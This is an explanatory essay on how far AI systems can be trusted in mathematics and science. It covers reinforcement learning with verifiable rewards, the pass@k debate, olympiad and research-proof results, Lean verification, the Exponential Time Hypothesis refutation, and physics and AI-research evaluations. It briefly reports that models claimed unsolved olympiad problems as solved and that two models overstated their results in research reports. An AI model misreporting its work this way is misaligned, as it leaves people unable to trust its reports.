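Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that training favours sound chains on average as long as they reach the right answer more often than unsound ones. The effect weakens as the gap between these success rates narrows. Suppose a fifth of a model's chains are sound, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time. If unsound chains are right 30% of the time, the average advantage is about 1.0 for sound chains and −0.2 for unsound ones. If unsound chains are right 80% of the time, these figures shrink to 0.2 and −0.05, and training does little to discourage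 unsound reasoning.

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, saw how large the problem can be. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on true-or-false logic questions, where a model can easily be right by luck. In one version the reward depended on the answer and the format. In another, the model also had to write each step's conclusion in formal logic, and it earned the full reward only if a theorem prover could verify every step. These are the results on the hard questions:

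| Training | Right answers | Right answers with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 9% |
| Reward for the answer | 91% | 22% |
| Reward for the answer and verified steps | 93% | 76% |

Training that rewarded only the final answer almost doubled accuracy, but most of the correct answers still lacked a valid argument. Another language model judged validity, and such judges tend to be lenient when the answer is right, so the true rates of valid reasoning could be lower. The gap between accuracy and valid reasoning also depends on the task. On puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the answer-only reward produced valid reasoning 48% to 69% of the time, depending on how many people the puzzle involved.

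### More ability or more reliability?

A model that solves a problem 90% of the time after training may have solved it occasionally before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training enables models to solve anything new. They compared trained models with their base models, the versions from before the training, using a metric called pass@k. This is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, then for a single problem:

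pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Imagine a test with two problems. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average scores are then:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. The base models were also already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. The researchers concluded that the training made existing abilities more reliable and often narrowed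 the range of problems a model could solve. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, could widen that range.

Wen and colleagues objected that pass@k counts lucky answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right. They therefore counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and another language model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for up to 1,024 attempts. It had no clear lead on easier problems, and none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

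Luck can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' results. They read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems it rarely solved, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. The reversal also appeared in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, gave another reason why pass@k can fall. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its chance of success per attempt is roughly one in eight, so its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%. Further training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it can make the model's attempts less varied and so make it less likely to solve other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, the model's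 average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but the model lost more problems than it gained.

Models have the most trouble learning from problems they fail on every attempt. Cai and colleagues addressed this by first showing the model a few worked solutions from a teacher model, chosen for problems at the edge of its ability, and then using reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The teacher probably supplied some of the new ability, so this result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings.

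The question was still open in November 2026, according to Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. In their experiments, training on hard problems most expanded the range of problems a model could solve, but long training on them made it lose the ability to solve easier ones. They think this explains why some studies report new abilities on unfamiliar tasks while others report losses in mathematics, where base models already do well. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites one of the more optimistic studies, ProRL, in which longer training let a model solve some problems that the base model had failed even after extensive sampling.

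The dispute is partly about what "can solve" means. A language model gives every possible text some nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that only realistic numbers of attempts are informative. For someone who asks a question once, a rise in the success rate from 2% to 90% is a large gain, even if the base model could already answer correctly on occasion. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how much the far larger training runs of leading developers add.

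### From failed olympiad proofs to perfect scores

A competition that requires full proofs is a better test of reasoning than one that grades only answers. In 2025, reasoning models scored close to the maximum on the AIME but did badly on the next stage for American students, the USA Mathematical Olympiad. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), 11 models attempted each of the Olympiad's six problems four times. Experienced mathematicians graded the proofs out of seven points per problem, for a maximum of 42.

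The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and seven of the 11 models averaged two points or fewer. Flawed logic was the most common error. The models also called essential steps trivial, or assumed that a pattern in small cases always held. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

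One mistake seems to come directly from training on final answers, which typically requires a model to put its answer in a box so that a program can find it. When asked for all the numbers with a certain property, the model QwQ correctly worked out that they were the even numbers, but then put only the number 2 in the box.

Four months later, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, and that the competition's coordinators graded them. OpenAI announced the same score for a model it had tested without entering the competition (Axios, *Google and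 OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025).

The scores of 12.6 and 35 points came from different systems on different problems. Google had trained its model on proofs, given it general hints about olympiad problems, and let it explore several solutions in parallel. Still, the result shows that the weakness in the spring of 2025 was not a fixed limit of language models. The organisers confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and correct, but said they had not validated the system that produced them.

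In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced the first perfect scores by AI systems at the competition, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored full marks.

### Research problems

Olympiad problems have short solutions that students can find in a few hours. A group of mathematicians set up the First Proof project to test AI on problems from their own research that they had solved but not published. They did not grade the first batch, in early 2026. OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions* that, for some of those problems, people selected the best of a few attempts to present.

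For the second batch, in June, the project paid experts to grade the proofs. Scientific American reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best system got six or seven of the ten problems essentially right. That system was built around ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and could query other language models when it stalled. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone got four or five. The systems also produced a great deal of worthless text, which the graders had to read.

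In the third batch, in October, a wrong proof could therefore lose marks, while a blank submission scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that, of the five systems, ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right, GPT-6 Astra got seven, and the others got four, three and none. The system that got three right, a version of Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit anything for five problems. Declining in this way is useful to mathematicians, and the models in *Proof or Bluff?* almost never did it.

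According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), these scores do not form a trend, because the problems and the marking changed between batches. A proof could also count as correct despite minor, easily fixed errors. Still, experts in the subject read the proofs and accepted most of those from the best systems.

### What Lean verifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. A language model can propose a proof by any means, including guesswork, and the kernel will reject it if any step fails.

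Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Someone who overlooks these conventions can write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove. A person therefore has to read the final statement and every definition it relies on. They should also confirm that the proof uses no unusual axioms, which Lean can list automatically, and contains no "sorry", the word that Lean accepts in place of a missing proof.

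A machine-checked proof can establish that a theorem is true without giving anyone much idea of why, because the proof may be too long to read. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* (2026) describes a project that generated Lean proofs about hundreds of small algebraic structures. The median proof had 334 lines, which a person could read, but the longest had 333,557 and took a computer more than a day to check.

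People also have to judge whether a result is new and important. In October 2025, GPT-5 found existing solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the problem list, did not know about. An OpenAI vice president mistakenly claimed that the model had solved ten open problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) recalled the episode in August 2026, when OpenAI published solutions to another ten open problems. Bloom called those results "big news".

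### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows what people can and can't learn from a checked proof. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic problem whose input is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false", each with three parts. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, or about 10³⁰ when n is 100. Computer scientists had found methods much faster than trying them all, but their running times all still grew exponentially with n. The hypothesis was that no method could avoid this. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis.

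On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a Lean proof, and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). Here 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. If it grew like the square root of n, for example, a problem with 10,000 variables would take around 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

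To refute the hypothesis, the formal statement has to be that one program works quickly for every number of variables. If the statement were instead that for every number of variables there is a program that works quickly, Lean would still accept a proof, but the proof would not refute the hypothesis. This second statement is trivially true. There are only finitely many different 3-SAT problems with, say, 50 variables, so a program for that number could contain a table of the answers, much like Block's conversation machine.

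Once people have confirmed the statement, the checked proof shows that the hypothesis is false. The argument is valid, and it is sound if the standard axioms of mathematics are true. Nobody needs to trust the model or ask whether its written reasoning was faithful. The proofs that assumed the hypothesis no longer show that their problems are hard, but the problems may still be hard. Whether P equals NP also remains open, because a running time can grow more slowly than an exponential and still grow far too fast to show that they are equal.

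The checked proof does not show how anyone found it. Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The evidence for this is the company's account, since the proof would be equally valid if a mathematician had supplied the main idea or if the model had failed many times first. One proof also does not show how often the model makes mistakes on other questions.

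In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI also released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P ≠ NP, and both proofs had versions for Lean, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with the help of AI that same month. An analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

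Memorised answers can't explain these results, because no solutions had been published. The models may have combined known techniques in new ways, as mathematicians also do. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI systems can produce long, sound and original arguments in mathematics.

### Physics calculations and research reports

A theoretical physicist's calculation usually has no formal proof, but other physicists can check its result. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3 per calculation.

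Several of the model's answers at first seemed wrong because the human solutions contained errors. A model that had copied those solutions would have repeated the errors, so these cases are especially good evidence that this model worked the answers out. However, the test graded final answers, and its problems were well defined, so the model didn't have to decide what was worth calculating.

Models did much worse when they had to do more of the research themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method,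 did better but did not fully solve the task.

These were different models from the one in *TheoPhysEval*, and inventing a method may be harder than completing a calculation. But the contrast fits what is known about training. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can tell good outputs from bad ones with little computation. Running an experiment to test a training method takes a lot of computation, and no simple program can decide whether a report describes the results fairly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning learned this way helps models much less with general questions than with checkable ones.

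A quick automatic check also helps after training, because it makes rare successes useful. If a model has a 2% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, it will probably produce at least one valid proof in 256 attempts, and Lean will identify it. If the model's accurate research reports were just as rare, someone would have to read all 256 reports and might still not know which one to believe.
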